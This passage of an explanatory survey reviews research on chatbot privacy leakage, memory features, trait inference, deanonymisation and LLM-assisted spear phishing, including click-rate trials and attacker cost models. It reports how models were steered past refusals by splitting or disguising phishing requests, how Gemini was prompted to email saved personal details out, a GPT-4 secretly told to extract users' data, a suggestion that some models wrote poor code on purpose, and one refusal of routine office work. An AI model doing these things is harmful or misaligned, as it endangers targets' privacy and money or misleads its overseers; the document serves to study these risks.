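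Sharma and colleagues likewise found slightly more leakage from reasoning versions of Qwen3 than from non-reasoning ones: 2.2% against 1.8% for the model with 8 billion weights, and 4.0% against 3.6% for the one with 4 billion. The reasoning versions also shared more of the facts that the task required, so they may have leaked more only because they said more. Across all the models, those that completed more of the task tended to leak more. Lengthening the conversation from one turn to six tripled the leak rate of the smaller reasoning model, from about 1.6% to 4.9%, but left the larger one's almost unchanged.

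Reasoning models do not inevitably overshare. Small ones leaked considerably less after Tamber and colleagues trained them on people's judgements about privacy.

### What memory features keep and pass on

If a person mentions something once to get help with a letter, a chatbot's memory feature can bring it up months later in an unrelated task.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, audited the memory feature in ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They created two fictional people, each with about 83 personal details, ranging from an address to a history of illness. They chose unusual details so that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess them. Posing as these people, they mentioned the details in ordinary conversations with each service but never asked it to remember them. They then deleted the chat history, left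 the memory feature on and checked what the service had kept.

In a second version, they asked for help with pasted text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this", as a forwarded email might. Finally, they deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Service | Details stored after ordinary chats | Details stored after pasted text | Average leak rate after full deletion |
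|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 84.3% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 44.6% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 47.0% | 2.1% |

The pasted text had the largest effect on Copilot, and it led Claude to save email addresses and phone numbers, which it had not done before. The services evidently did not always distinguish a user's own request to remember something from the same words in a document.

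The list of saved memories did not reliably show users what a service had kept. Asking about individual details revealed an average of 21 percentage points more of them than the list did. After the ordinary chats, Gemini and Copilot listed no saved details, although each had kept at least a third of the details.

The deletion results are worrying but harder to interpret. ChatGPT still produced details that would be difficult to guess, such as a specific bowel disease. But it also produced facts with only a few possible values, such as relationship status, so some of the apparent leaks could be lucky guesses.

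The audit's email test is the most direct evidence of harm because it checked whether saved details could reach someone else. When a chatbot tells users what it has saved about them, it exposes those details to others only if several people share the account. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and used prompts designed to make it send saved details to an outside recipient. They counted a detail as leaked only if it arrived in the email and had not appeared in the current conversation. Gemini disclosed 59 details (71%) at least once, including a home address, relatives' names, immigration status and a miscarriage. It disclosed only 10% of identifiers.

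Measured across all attempts, the leak rate was 31.9%. The two figures are compatible because repeated attempts add up. If a detail had a 31.9% chance of leaking each time, and the attempts were independent, the chance that it would leak at least once in three attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.319)^3 \approx 0.68$$

The 71% is thus closer to what a persistent attacker could collect than to what one ordinary email would contain. Jarin and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. It covered only Gemini because the other services did not send emails on their own during the study, so it cannot show whether Gemini is less safe than its competitors.

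### Faults in the product around the model

Some well-known exposures of private chats were unrelated to what a model wrote. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Later that year, Google Search indexed users' conversations with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, according to a news report that Mireshghallah and colleagues cite.

These are ordinary software and publishing faults that could affect any service that stores messages. A company can fix them by correcting the code, restricting who can open a page or removing pages from search results, but retraining the model would not help. These fixes would not stop an assistant from putting a child's medical notes in an email to a logistics officer.

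## How chat models profile a target and write phishing messages

A leaked address or medical note can make a phishing message more convincing, but an attacker can usually start with what the target has already put online. Spear phishing used to be slow because a person had to read that material, work out what would interest the target, write the message and often build a fake login page to link to. A chat model can help with each of these steps.

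The cost of this work largely decides who receives such messages. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and brings in a sum *V*, it pays only when

$$p \times V > c$$

where *c* is the cost of preparing it for one person. Suppose that one attack in a hundred succeeds and brings in $500. The average return is $5, which would not cover an hour of research, so an attacker working by hand has to pick rich or powerful targets. If a model cuts the cost to a few cents, the same attack pays against almost anyone. These numbers are invented, but Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, makes the same argument. It doesn't require a model to write better than a skilled fraudster, only adequately and cheaply.

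### Inferring traits from ordinary posts

A model can work out facts about people that they never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an invented comment about getting stuck at a junction while waiting to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often turn this way. It used general knowledge of Melbourne's traffic, not memorised information about the writer, so removing personal data from its training text would not have prevented the inference.

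To measure this ability, the team collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They read every profile themselves and recorded what they could tell about the writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then gave nine models the comments and asked them to infer the same traits. GPT-4 got 85.5% right with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. The largest LLaMA-2 model got 66% right and the smallest 51%.

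GPT-4 was most accurate at identifying a target's sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and least accurate on income (62.5%). It identified the correct location in 86.2% of cases, which could help a phisher choose a local bank or council to impersonate.

The human readers spent about 112 hours on the profiles. Staab and colleagues estimate that a model does the same work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. The models also had less information, because the readers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web in difficult cases.

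However, the test counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the human readers, who did not know the writers and could have been wrong. It also left out any trait the readers could not infer with reasonable confidence. GPT-4 therefore matched the readers on 85.5% of the traits they could infer, and its success rate on a random person's traits would be lower. A patient human could have drawn nearly all the same conclusions, but more slowly.

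Anonymising text gave only limited protection against this profiling. After a commercial tool removed places, ages, organisations and similar details, GPT-4 still named the right location about 55% of the time. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the traits that people had found easiest to spot, but by less than 8 points on the hardest. The harder inferences rely on regional slang and passing context, which the tool did not remove.

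The models seldom refused. LLaMA-2 answered every request, and Google's PaLM 2 models refused most often, turning down 10.7%. Many of those refusals involved comments about subjects such as domestic violence, so the models may have refused for reasons other than privacy.

An attacker can also run a chatbot that draws personal information out of its users. Staab and colleagues simulated this by secretly instructing GPT-4 to find out each user's age, sex and place of residence while keeping up a friendly conversation. Other copies of GPT-4 played 20 invented users and were told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed 59% of the facts correctly. Real people might be more careful than the simulated users, or less careful because nobody would have warned them.

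Later models did much better on a different test. Alongside their LLM-PBE experiments, Li, Hong and colleagues used a separate open-source toolkit to test five versions of Claude on 7,823 comments that other models had written as invented people. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers and counted a trait as correct if any of the model's three guesses matched it.

| Model | Traits correct within three guesses | Score on MMLU, the general knowledge test |
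|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 35.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.7% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 82.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.1% | 88.7% |

Li, Hong and colleagues conclude that more capable models are better at inferring personal data. The order of the models supports this, but between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, the inference score rose by 44 points while the general knowledge score rose by only 12. Claude 2.1 may have refused more of the requests, which could explain the mismatch because the scores do not separate refusals from wrong guesses. Among the four newer models, the gain in inference is much smaller and closely tracks general ability.

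### Linking an anonymous account to a name

A few inferred traits can be enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that postcode, date of birth and sex together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. The paper also tested whether models could work out a person's name from their anonymous posts.

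They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. This gave the team the right answers in advance. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An agent, meaning a model that can carry out a series of actions by itself, then searched the web for the person who fitted the summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and for nearly all the others it gave no name. Researchers describe such results with two numbers:

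$$\text{precision} = \frac{226}{226 + 25} \approx 90\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{226}{338} \approx 67\%$$

Precision is the share of the agent's answers that were right, and recall is the share of all users that the agent found. Each search cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

A phisher more often has the opposite problem of knowing the target's name and wanting the private account where that person talks about hobbies, debts or an illness. Lermen and colleagues tested this direction too, with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system has four steps:

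1. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. Software converts every summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A model compares those candidates and picks the likeliest, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the system answers only if the score is high enough.

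With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. Without the third step, it found 4.4%, and an older method that compares lists of attributes found 0.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from the third step, where a model weighs the candidates, a task that used to need a person.

People who write more are easier to find. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, researchers split each person's comments into two profiles and tried to match the two. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

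These recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous. The test used forum accounts whose owners had linked them to LinkedIn, and Lermen and colleagues say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real attacks, but it could be higher, because every LinkedIn profile in the test had a matching account. Many real targets will have no such account, and the system could match any of them to the wrong person.

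The team also tested the agent on 33 published interviews with scientists, from which Anthropic had removed identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the scientists correctly and two incorrectly, and it refused or gave no name for the rest. The researchers had no list of right answers, so they checked the matches by hand. Nine apparent matches from such a small set are still worrying, because these people had not chosen to link their words to their identities.

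### Writing the message

Hazell's study shows that in 2023 an attacker could leave most of the work of spear phishing to language models. GPT-4 wrote a program that collected the Wikipedia page of every British MP elected in 2019, and GPT-3.5 condensed each page into a short biography. Hazell then asked GPT-4 what a spear phishing email needs to be effective, and checked its answer against published research. GPT-4's list included personal details, a relevant subject, an appeal to emotions such as fear or curiosity, and a sender with authority. Hazell combined these principles with the biographies to generate emails for more than 600 MPs.

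GPT-4 was trained to refuse explicit requests for spear phishing emails. But a security trainer might ask what makes these emails work, and the later request to write to an MP looked like ordinary correspondence.

Generating a phishing email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with more advanced models. Hazell estimated that an attacker using Anthropic's Claude could produce 1,000 emails in under two hours for $10. Hazell, who had no formal background in cybersecurity, completed the main steps in a few hours, and most of that work would not need to be repeated for a second campaign.

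The quality of the phishing emails varied with the model. In the published samples, the older GPT-3 wrote a letter that could have gone to any politician. GPT-3.5 added the MP's constituency and a local concern but stayed vague. GPT-4 mentioned the MP's earlier career and family background and tailored the appeal to the MP's political values. A chat model built on the first LLaMA sometimes matched GPT-3.5, but some of its emails were poor or irrelevant.

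According to Hazell, chat models reduce the effort, money and skill an attacker needs. The model can process long, untidy biographies that would tire a human reader, and it rarely makes the spelling mistakes that give many scams away. This helps someone who writes poor English more than it helps an experienced fraudster.

Hazell's study is good evidence about cost but weak evidence about harm. MPs are unusually easy to research because each has a public biography. Hazell also judged the emails by reading them, and admits that parts were exaggerated or contrived.

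*From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger test based on 2,109 real phishing emails reported by companies and security specialists. GPT-4 turned each one into a description of an email to write, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard wrote new emails from the descriptions without needing a jailbreak. GPT-4's emails had the most word overlap with the originals, scoring 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Bard's had the least, at 0.58. These scores show that the models could reproduce the content of known scams, but they do not measure persuasion. An email that improved on the original would lose points for using different words.

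### Building the fake page

Most phishing emails link to a web page, usually a copy of a familiar login page that passes the victim's password to the attacker. Building one used to take some programming skill or a ready-made kit bought from another criminal.

Saha Roy and colleagues found that models refused an open request for a phishing site but would write the same site in parts. They asked for a design inspired by a well-known company, then a login form, then code to send on whatever a visitor typed, all of which web developers routinely request. Three computer science students each built sites this way, needing about 10 to 13 prompts for a basic one, depending on the model. The student who specialised in security did no better than the others, but all three could program, so the result does not show that a complete beginner would succeed.

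The models could also write the prompts. Given a few of the students' examples, they produced many similar ones, which the team used to generate 80 sites per model. Ten were ordinary login pages, and the other 70 each used one of seven tricks, mostly for evading phishing detection software. A site counted as working only if it had every function requested in the prompt.

| Model | Working sites, ordinary login page | Working sites, all eight types |
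|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 of 10 | 72 of 80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 of 10 | 65 of 80 |
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 64 of 80 |
| Bard | 8 of 10 | 41 of 80 |

GPT-4's pages also looked most like the originals, and about half scored above 4 out of 5 for appearance. The researchers then put harmless versions of the 160 best sites online, along with 160 that copied human-made phishing pages. Security tools detected the two groups at similar rates. On this evidence, the models of 2023 made phishing sites easier to produce but did not make them harder to detect.

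By 2026, coding agents could build a working copy of a website from a screenshot. Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, gave 40 models a screenshot of a real website and asked for a copy. The agents created the files and ran the commands without a human approving each step. GPT-5.2-Codex produced a running site on all five attempts and needed about 11 minutes of processing. Its copies were among the closest to the original.

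### Why the request itself reveals so little

A university's IT office could legitimately ask a chat model for a short, friendly notice telling staff that their passwords expire on Friday and that they should sign in to renew them, with a space for the link. A criminal could send the same request, receive the same notice and add a link to a fake page. The two emails would differ only in the address behind the link, which the model never receives.

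The harm depends on who sends the notice and where the link leads. If one in every thousand people who ask a model to write it is a criminal, a model that refuses turns away 999 honest people for each criminal it stops. A more intelligent model could not tell them apart either, because nothing in the request distinguishes them. Hazell makes a similar point about marketing emails, which also use personal details and urgency to get people to click.

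The same difficulty appears in the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for Saha Roy and colleagues. One was a request for a notice that a real streaming service might well send, offering a free extension to a customer whose account had expired.

Filtering the training data would not help much either. As Hazell points out, nobody knows which texts a developer could remove to stop a model from writing deceptive emails without making it worse at writing honest ones. Even an explicit request for a phishing email can be legitimate, since security teams need simulated ones to train staff.

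Misuse is a little easier to recognize in requests for fake login pages, because few people have a legitimate reason to copy a bank's login page exactly and have it forward passwords to a private email address. A model given the whole project has reason to refuse, so it helped Saha Roy and colleagues to split the project into innocent parts. A company that runs a closed model can also look beyond a single prompt, for example at other requests from the same account.

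### What the refusal tests measured

Researchers have tried to measure how often models refuse phishing requests, but they define compliance differently. Çetin, Birinci and colleagues, in *Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs*, tested four models in August 2024, including two that they tested through both the company's website and its API. They counted a model as complying if it produced the requested content, which for web pages could be working code or only guidance on building the page.

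Researchers used seven direct prompts and six elaborate ones. Most of the direct prompts named the phishing material or the brand to imitate, while the elaborate ones hid the purpose behind an office task such as a staff survey. They sent each prompt ten times for an email and ten times for a website.

| Model | Email, direct | Email, disguised | Website, direct | Website, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
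| Gemini (API) | 14% | 97% | 61% | 17% |
| Gemini (website) | 57% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-4o (API) | 71% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| GPT-4o (website) | 79% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% | 87% | 86% | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The high figures for direct requests are more troubling, because GPT-4o wrote the email more than 70% of the time even though many of the prompts made the purpose plain. But some of these prompts were presented as training or research, which a developer might reasonably want a model to help with. The two open models, Llama 3 and Mixtral, refused least often.

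The near-perfect compliance with disguised requests is harder to judge. If a prompt reads exactly like a request from a human resources department, a model that answers it is doing what an honest user would want. The results give this view some support, since 13% of the emails from disguised prompts played on the recipient's fear of losing something, compared with 31% of those from direct prompts. An attacker who hides the purpose often gets a blander email and has to add the threat by hand.

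Disguising the prompts also made the web pages worse. The reviewers rated 48% of the pages from direct prompts as nearly ready to use, but only 28% of those from disguised prompts. Only about 5% of all responses counted as compliant included server-side code that could store a stolen password. The prompts had not asked for this code, so its absence does not show that the models would have refused to write it.

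Each percentage also comes from very few prompts. Gemini's 14% through the API is 10 successes out of 70, which could mean that one prompt worked every time and the other six never did. Different wording could have changed the figure substantially. Gemini's results also differed between its API and its website, which suggests that refusal depends partly on the product around the model, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

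Stuckey, Wimmer and Rebman (2025), in *Ethical safeguards and vulnerabilities in large language models*, ran a smaller and less formal comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama2, Perplexity and Poe. They asked each service for an email from human resources that offered staff a chance to win a gift card for completing a survey. They report only whether each service wrote the email, with no rates over repeated attempts. Five of the six wrote it. Claude first asked whether the survey was genuine, and declined even after the researchers said it was, because the email could be used for phishing.

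That refusal shows a drawback of caution, since the service would also have refused a real human resources department. Stuckey and colleagues classed the other services' replies as phishing emails, but by their own account most looked like ordinary company messages, so a reader could fairly say that five services did routine office work and one refused.

They then asked for a web page that hid the survey behind a login form. ChatGPT, Llama2, Mistral and Poe wrote it. Claude declined, and so did Perplexity, which had written the email. This fits the idea that a page collecting passwords is a clearer sign of phishing than the email is. The evidence is weak, though, because Perplexity and Poe offer several companies' models, and a different model on the same service might have responded differently.

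Malloy and Tegawende's 2026 test of coding agents used a stricter measure of success, requiring the copied site to run without errors. Refusals and failed attempts both scored zero. Every prompt presented the user as an instructor on a university cybersecurity course. Of the 37 models in the published results, 21 produced at least one running site.

Most of the zeros probably reflect poor performance rather than caution. All five Llama models scored zero, for example, because they tended to explain how to build the site instead of creating the files. A person with some programming experience could have fixed many of the failed sites with small corrections. Reading the scores as refusal rates would make the least capable models look the safest.

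The paper is inconsistent about how many models refused. There are none in its description of the method, but two in its results, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3. The activity records support the results. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 520 tokens, compared with about 370,000 for the older Claude Opus 4. If Claude Opus 4.5 did refuse, it rejected a request that Claude Opus 4 fulfilled every time by building a running site. Every OpenAI and Google model in the test produced working copies on at least some attempts.

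Even here, a refusal is not clearly the right answer, because university instructors do use imitation phishing pages in class, which made the researchers' story plausible. Malloy and Tegawende also suggest that some models may have deliberately written poor code instead of refusing openly, which would be hard to tell from ordinary failure.

### Wrong login addresses given by accident

A model can also help phishers who never prompt it. When a user asks where to log in to a bank or shop, the model may give an address that the company does not own. In 2025, researchers at Netcraft, an internet security company, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in ordinary language for the login pages of 50 brands, according to SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say*.

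Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the model gave 131 web addresses and that 34% of them did not belong to the brand. Nearly 30% were unregistered or inactive, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses. The unregistered addresses are more dangerous because a criminal can buy one, put a copy of the login page there and wait for the model to send people to it, without writing any emails.

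Chat models produce false web addresses by the same kind of guessing that produces false email addresses. A brand's name followed by a word like "login" makes a plausible web address whether or not the company uses it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk* explains that models make more of these mistakes with smaller brands because those brands appear less often in the training data. Customers of a small regional bank may therefore face a greater risk than those of a famous one, and they are also less likely to notice that the address is wrong.

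Netcraft found that 34% of the addresses the model listed did not belong to the brand. This does not establish its conclusion that more than one user in three could end up on such a site, because a model may give the correct address far more often than any of the wrong ones. Most of the wrong addresses also led only to an error page or an empty site at the time of the test.

In one case, however, Perplexity was asked for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo and gave a link to an actual phishing site as its first source. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, so it probably found an existing fake page rather than inventing an address. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs as Scammers Exploit AI* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, warns that criminals already write web pages designed to look trustworthy to language models, hoping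 that chatbots will include them in their answers.

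## Whether AI-written phishing works, in experiments and in practice

Researchers usually test a phishing email by sending people a harmless version and counting how many click the link. To complete a real theft, the victim must normally also enter a password or pay. All the field experiments described here stopped at the click, so they do not measure how much money an email would bring in.

### Two small university trials

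In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues describe a 2023 test on 112 people they recruited around Harvard University. The recruits expected targeted marketing emails and answered a few questions about their activities and the brands they bought. Many mentioned Starbucks, so the team based its emails on Starbucks. The team randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

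One group received an existing phishing email, and a second received one written by GPT-4. A third received an email that the researchers wrote by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message credible, relevant and consistent with what the reader is used to. The last group received an email that the researchers produced using both GPT-4 and the V-Triad.

| Email | Click rate |
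|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19–28% |
| GPT-4 | 30–44% |
| Human method (V-Triad) | 69–79% |
| GPT-4 with the human method | 43–81% |

GPT-4's emails drew more clicks than an ordinary scam email but far fewer than emails written by a person who followed the rules. The range of click rates for the combined method is too wide to show whether GPT-4 improved or weakened the human method. Each group had only about 28 people, so one more click would raise its rate by more than three percentage points. The emails also used the same theme for everyone, so the test provides little evidence about spear phishing.

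The team's next experiment did test spear phishing. The preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) first reported it, and *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The 101 recruits again expected marketing emails. They told the researchers their university and field of work, which made them easier to find online. GPT-4o searched the web for each person, usually read two to five sources and wrote a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write an email.

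The profiles were accurate and sufficiently detailed in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. One group received these emails exactly as the software produced them. For another, two researchers could first correct the profile or the text. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| Email | People who clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly edited | 3 of 26 | 12% |
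| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Fully automatic | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Automatic, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The automatic emails clearly did better than spam. Even with so few people, the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, running from about 4% to 29% for the spam and 35% to 71% for the automatic emails. Human corrections made almost no difference, and most corrections to the text changed only a word or two.

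The apparent tie between the software and the human experts is less reliable, because a formatting fault changed the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received those emails, 72% clicked (8 of 11), compared with 38% of the others (5 of 13). Without the fault, the experts might have done worse than the software, but 13 people are too few to be sure.

The experts also aimed to write an invitation to a research project that would suit people in many fields, while the software used facts about each recipient. About 40% of the people in the two AI groups said that personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. The comparison would have been fairer if the experts had been given the same profiles.

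### The Reuters test with older volunteers

In 2025, Reuters journalists worked with Heiding to test AI-written phishing on older Americans, who lose large sums to online fraud. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance news site, reprinted their report. The journalists got five chatbots to write several dozen phishing emails, sometimes by using simple pretexts, and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Heiding then sent one to three of these emails to each of 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California.

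Heiding and Lermen (2025) report in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that 12 volunteers clicked on phishing emails. News coverage gave this as 11%, the share of volunteers who clicked. But the volunteers received 268 emails, so only 4.5% of the emails worked. The lower figure is the one to compare with most other studies, because they sent each person a single email.

The Reuters result looks less dramatic beside a figure from the security company Proofpoint, which told Reuters that 5.8% of the millions of test emails its clients sent to their own employees in 2024 had succeeded. The Reuters test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show that the chatbots wrote better scams than people do. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful. But the reporters had picked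 the most persuasive emails, as a criminal might.

The results do not rank the chatbots either. Emails from Meta AI drew 8 clicks from 91 emails, while ChatGPT's drew none from 33. If ChatGPT's emails had really been as effective as the average in the test, the chance of seeing no clicks would still have been

$$(1 - 0.045)^{33} \approx 0.22$$

or more than one in five. One retired physician who clicked on a discount offer could not explain why, and said he did not need a discount.

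### A trial on 7,741 university employees

The best evidence on automatic spear phishing comes from Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students.

The team assumed that the attacker starts with nothing but a list of email addresses. The software then works through four steps:

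1. It searches the web for each address and downloads the first five pages.
2. One model extracts what each page reveals about the owner of the address, and a larger one combines the results into a profile.
3. A third model reads the profile and chooses the most suitable of 12 invented senders, who come from outside organisations such as conferences and training programmes.
4. A fine-tuned version of the third model writes an email from that sender on a subject it chooses.

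The researchers ran all these models on their own hardware, as a criminal might do to keep AI companies from seeing the requests. The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion weights.

The search found public information for 4,010 employees. The team randomly chose 100 of them to receive human-written spear-phishing emails and 600 to receive generic emails, and the remaining 3,310 received the automatic ones. The 3,731 employees without public information could receive only generic emails. A senior researcher with phishing experience wrote the 100 human emails using the same information and invented senders. The researcher spent five minutes on research and two on writing for each person.

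One of the two generic emails asked staff to change a password, and a person had adapted it from the university's earlier security training. GPT-4o wrote the other, an invitation to a staff survey.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks as a share of delivered emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by GPT-4o | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
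| Personalised automatically | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

GPT-4o's generic email did no better than the human-written one, so fluent writing alone gave the attacker no advantage here. The advantage came from using facts about the recipient.

### How much the personalisation added

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for automatic personalisation, which they calculated by dividing the 330 clicks by all the emails they sent. Their other rates use only delivered emails, which would make this rate 10.4%. The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 3.9%.

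They also report that personalisation raised the click rate 2.74 times, although 10.0 divided by 3.9 is only 2.56. The larger figure evidently comes from combining all the personalised emails, including those the human researcher wrote:

$$\frac{(330 + 24)/(3{,}177 + 99)}{(79 + 65)/(1{,}918 + 1{,}735)} = \frac{10.8\%}{3.9\%} \approx 2.74$$

The ratio is about 2.6 when the human emails are excluded and only delivered emails are counted. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, instead gives 2.4 for automatic personalised emails over generic ones. In the paper, 2.4 is the advantage of human personalisation over automatic personalisation.

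A more serious weakness of all these comparisons with generic email is that most people who received generic emails had no public information online, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected clicking. For example, some of their accounts may have been inactive. The 600 people who had public information but received generic emails make a better comparison group. They clicked on 32 of 547 delivered emails, or 5.9%. The click rate for automatically personalised emails was about 1.8 times as high, whereas the paper's summary reports a near-tripling. Even so, if personalisation did nothing, a gap this large would appear by chance in only about one trial in a thousand.

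The benefit also depended on how much information the software had found. Czybik and colleagues divided people into three groups by profile length.

| Profile | Automatic personalised email | Generic emails, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

Personalisation roughly doubled the click rate among people with short or medium profiles but hardly helped with long ones. The exact ratios are uncertain because each click rate for generic emails is based on only about 180 emails. But the click rate for personalised emails clearly fell as profiles got longer, from 12% to 6%. This surprised the researchers, who had expected more information to make the emails more convincing.

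They suggest that the models paraphrased the facts in long profiles and strayed from them. The evidence for this is thin, because 70% of emails in the long-profile group had very few main words in common with the profile, compared with 65% and 62% in the other two groups, and that difference seems too small to halve the click rate. People with long profiles may also have clicked less because they are established academics who get so many unexpected invitations that they ignore them.

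The human researcher's 24.2% shows how much better the automatic emails could have been, since both used the same information. That rate comes from 99 emails by one skilled writer, with a plausible range of about 17% to 34%. A better model could surpass what one person writes in two minutes, so the experiment does not support treating the rate as an upper limit for more advanced models, as Czybik and colleagues do. In a small informal trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the team's local models.

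### Ethics and limits of the trial

The researchers ran their experiment as part of the university's compulsory security training, so employees did not give individual consent and could not withdraw. The researchers argue that this added little risk, because the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway. The data protection officers, the university's administration and its elected staff council approved the plan.

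The council also required that nobody be able to link a click to an employee, to protect staff from punishment. As a result, employees could not withdraw even after the study, since removing one person's result would have required a record of who had clicked. The team read every email before sending it and removed four with unsuitable content. It has not published the software, because anyone could enter an address and get a phishing email back.

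A week before the first phishing email, the university told all employees that a test was coming and advised them to delete anything suspicious. Regular training may also have made them more cautious than staff elsewhere. Both would lower the click rates. The university also exempted the emails from its spam filter, which a real attacker could not arrange. This probably made little difference, because the university's filtering systems flagged only 1 of the team's 3,949 phishing emails when the team tested them.

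The personalised and generic emails also differed in subject. Staff had seen password warnings like the generic one in earlier training, while many of the personalised emails offered invitations or collaborations. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the offer rather than the personal details. An experiment could separate the two effects by sending everyone a conference invitation and personalising half of the invitations.

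### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and estimate about $100 for 50.5 hours of computing at $2 an hour. For 4,010 emails, that comes to $0.03 each. The introduction to the paper gives a different figure, $150 for 3,310 people, or about $0.045 each. Czybik and colleagues do not explain the $150, so the itemised $0.03 is the better estimate. (They prepared emails for all 4,010 people with public information but sent the automatic ones to only 3,310.) The cost of a click is then

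$$\frac{\text{cost per email}}{\text{click rate}} = \frac{\$0.03}{0.10} = \$0.30$$

The higher figure would make the cost per click $0.45. The human researcher needed seven minutes per email, or about 29 minutes per click, which comes to nearly $17 at the average American wage in early 2024 of $34.55 an hour. The human emails were more than twice as effective, but each click cost over fifty times as much.

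An attacker could instead send a generic email for almost nothing. Among 1,000 people whose information is public, generic emails would draw about 59 clicks and automatic ones about 104. The extra 45 clicks would cost $30, or roughly $0.67 each. These amounts exclude the cost of web domains, the fake site and the work of turning a click into money.

Heiding and colleagues included some of these costs in a model of the attacker's profit. In simplified form, the hourly profit is

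$$N\,(p\,q\,m - C) - w$$

where *N* is the number of emails sent per hour, *p* the click rate, *q* the chance that a click leads to a payment, *m* the payment, *C* the cost per email and *w* what the attacker could earn in an ordinary job. They assumed $136 per payment, one payment for every 43 clicks, five cents per automatic email and one minute of the attacker's time for each. With the 54% click rate from their experiment, an automatic email earns about $1.67 after its five-cent cost. At 60 emails an hour, the attacker makes $66 more than the American wage. A human expert earns slightly more per email but sends only two an hour and ends up $31 below the wage.

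The profit in this model comes mostly from speed, but it also depends on the click rate. If the rate is 10%, as in Braunschweig, each automatic email earns $0.27. The attacker then makes $18 an hour less than the American wage, but $14 more than the worldwide average of $2.25. Heiding and colleagues also estimated that building the software takes 260 hours and costs about $16,000. An attacker in a low-wage country would recover this after about 9,900 targets at a 54% click rate, or about 69,000 at 10%. Coding agents have probably cut the development cost since then.

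The model's least supported estimate is the chance that a click leads to a payment. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for phishing, so they used the rate at which visitors to commercial websites become customers, which ranges from 0.6% to 7.9% between industries. Someone who clicks on a fake conference invitation may behave differently from someone shopping for food. The model is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting what a criminal would earn.

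### Which personal details help

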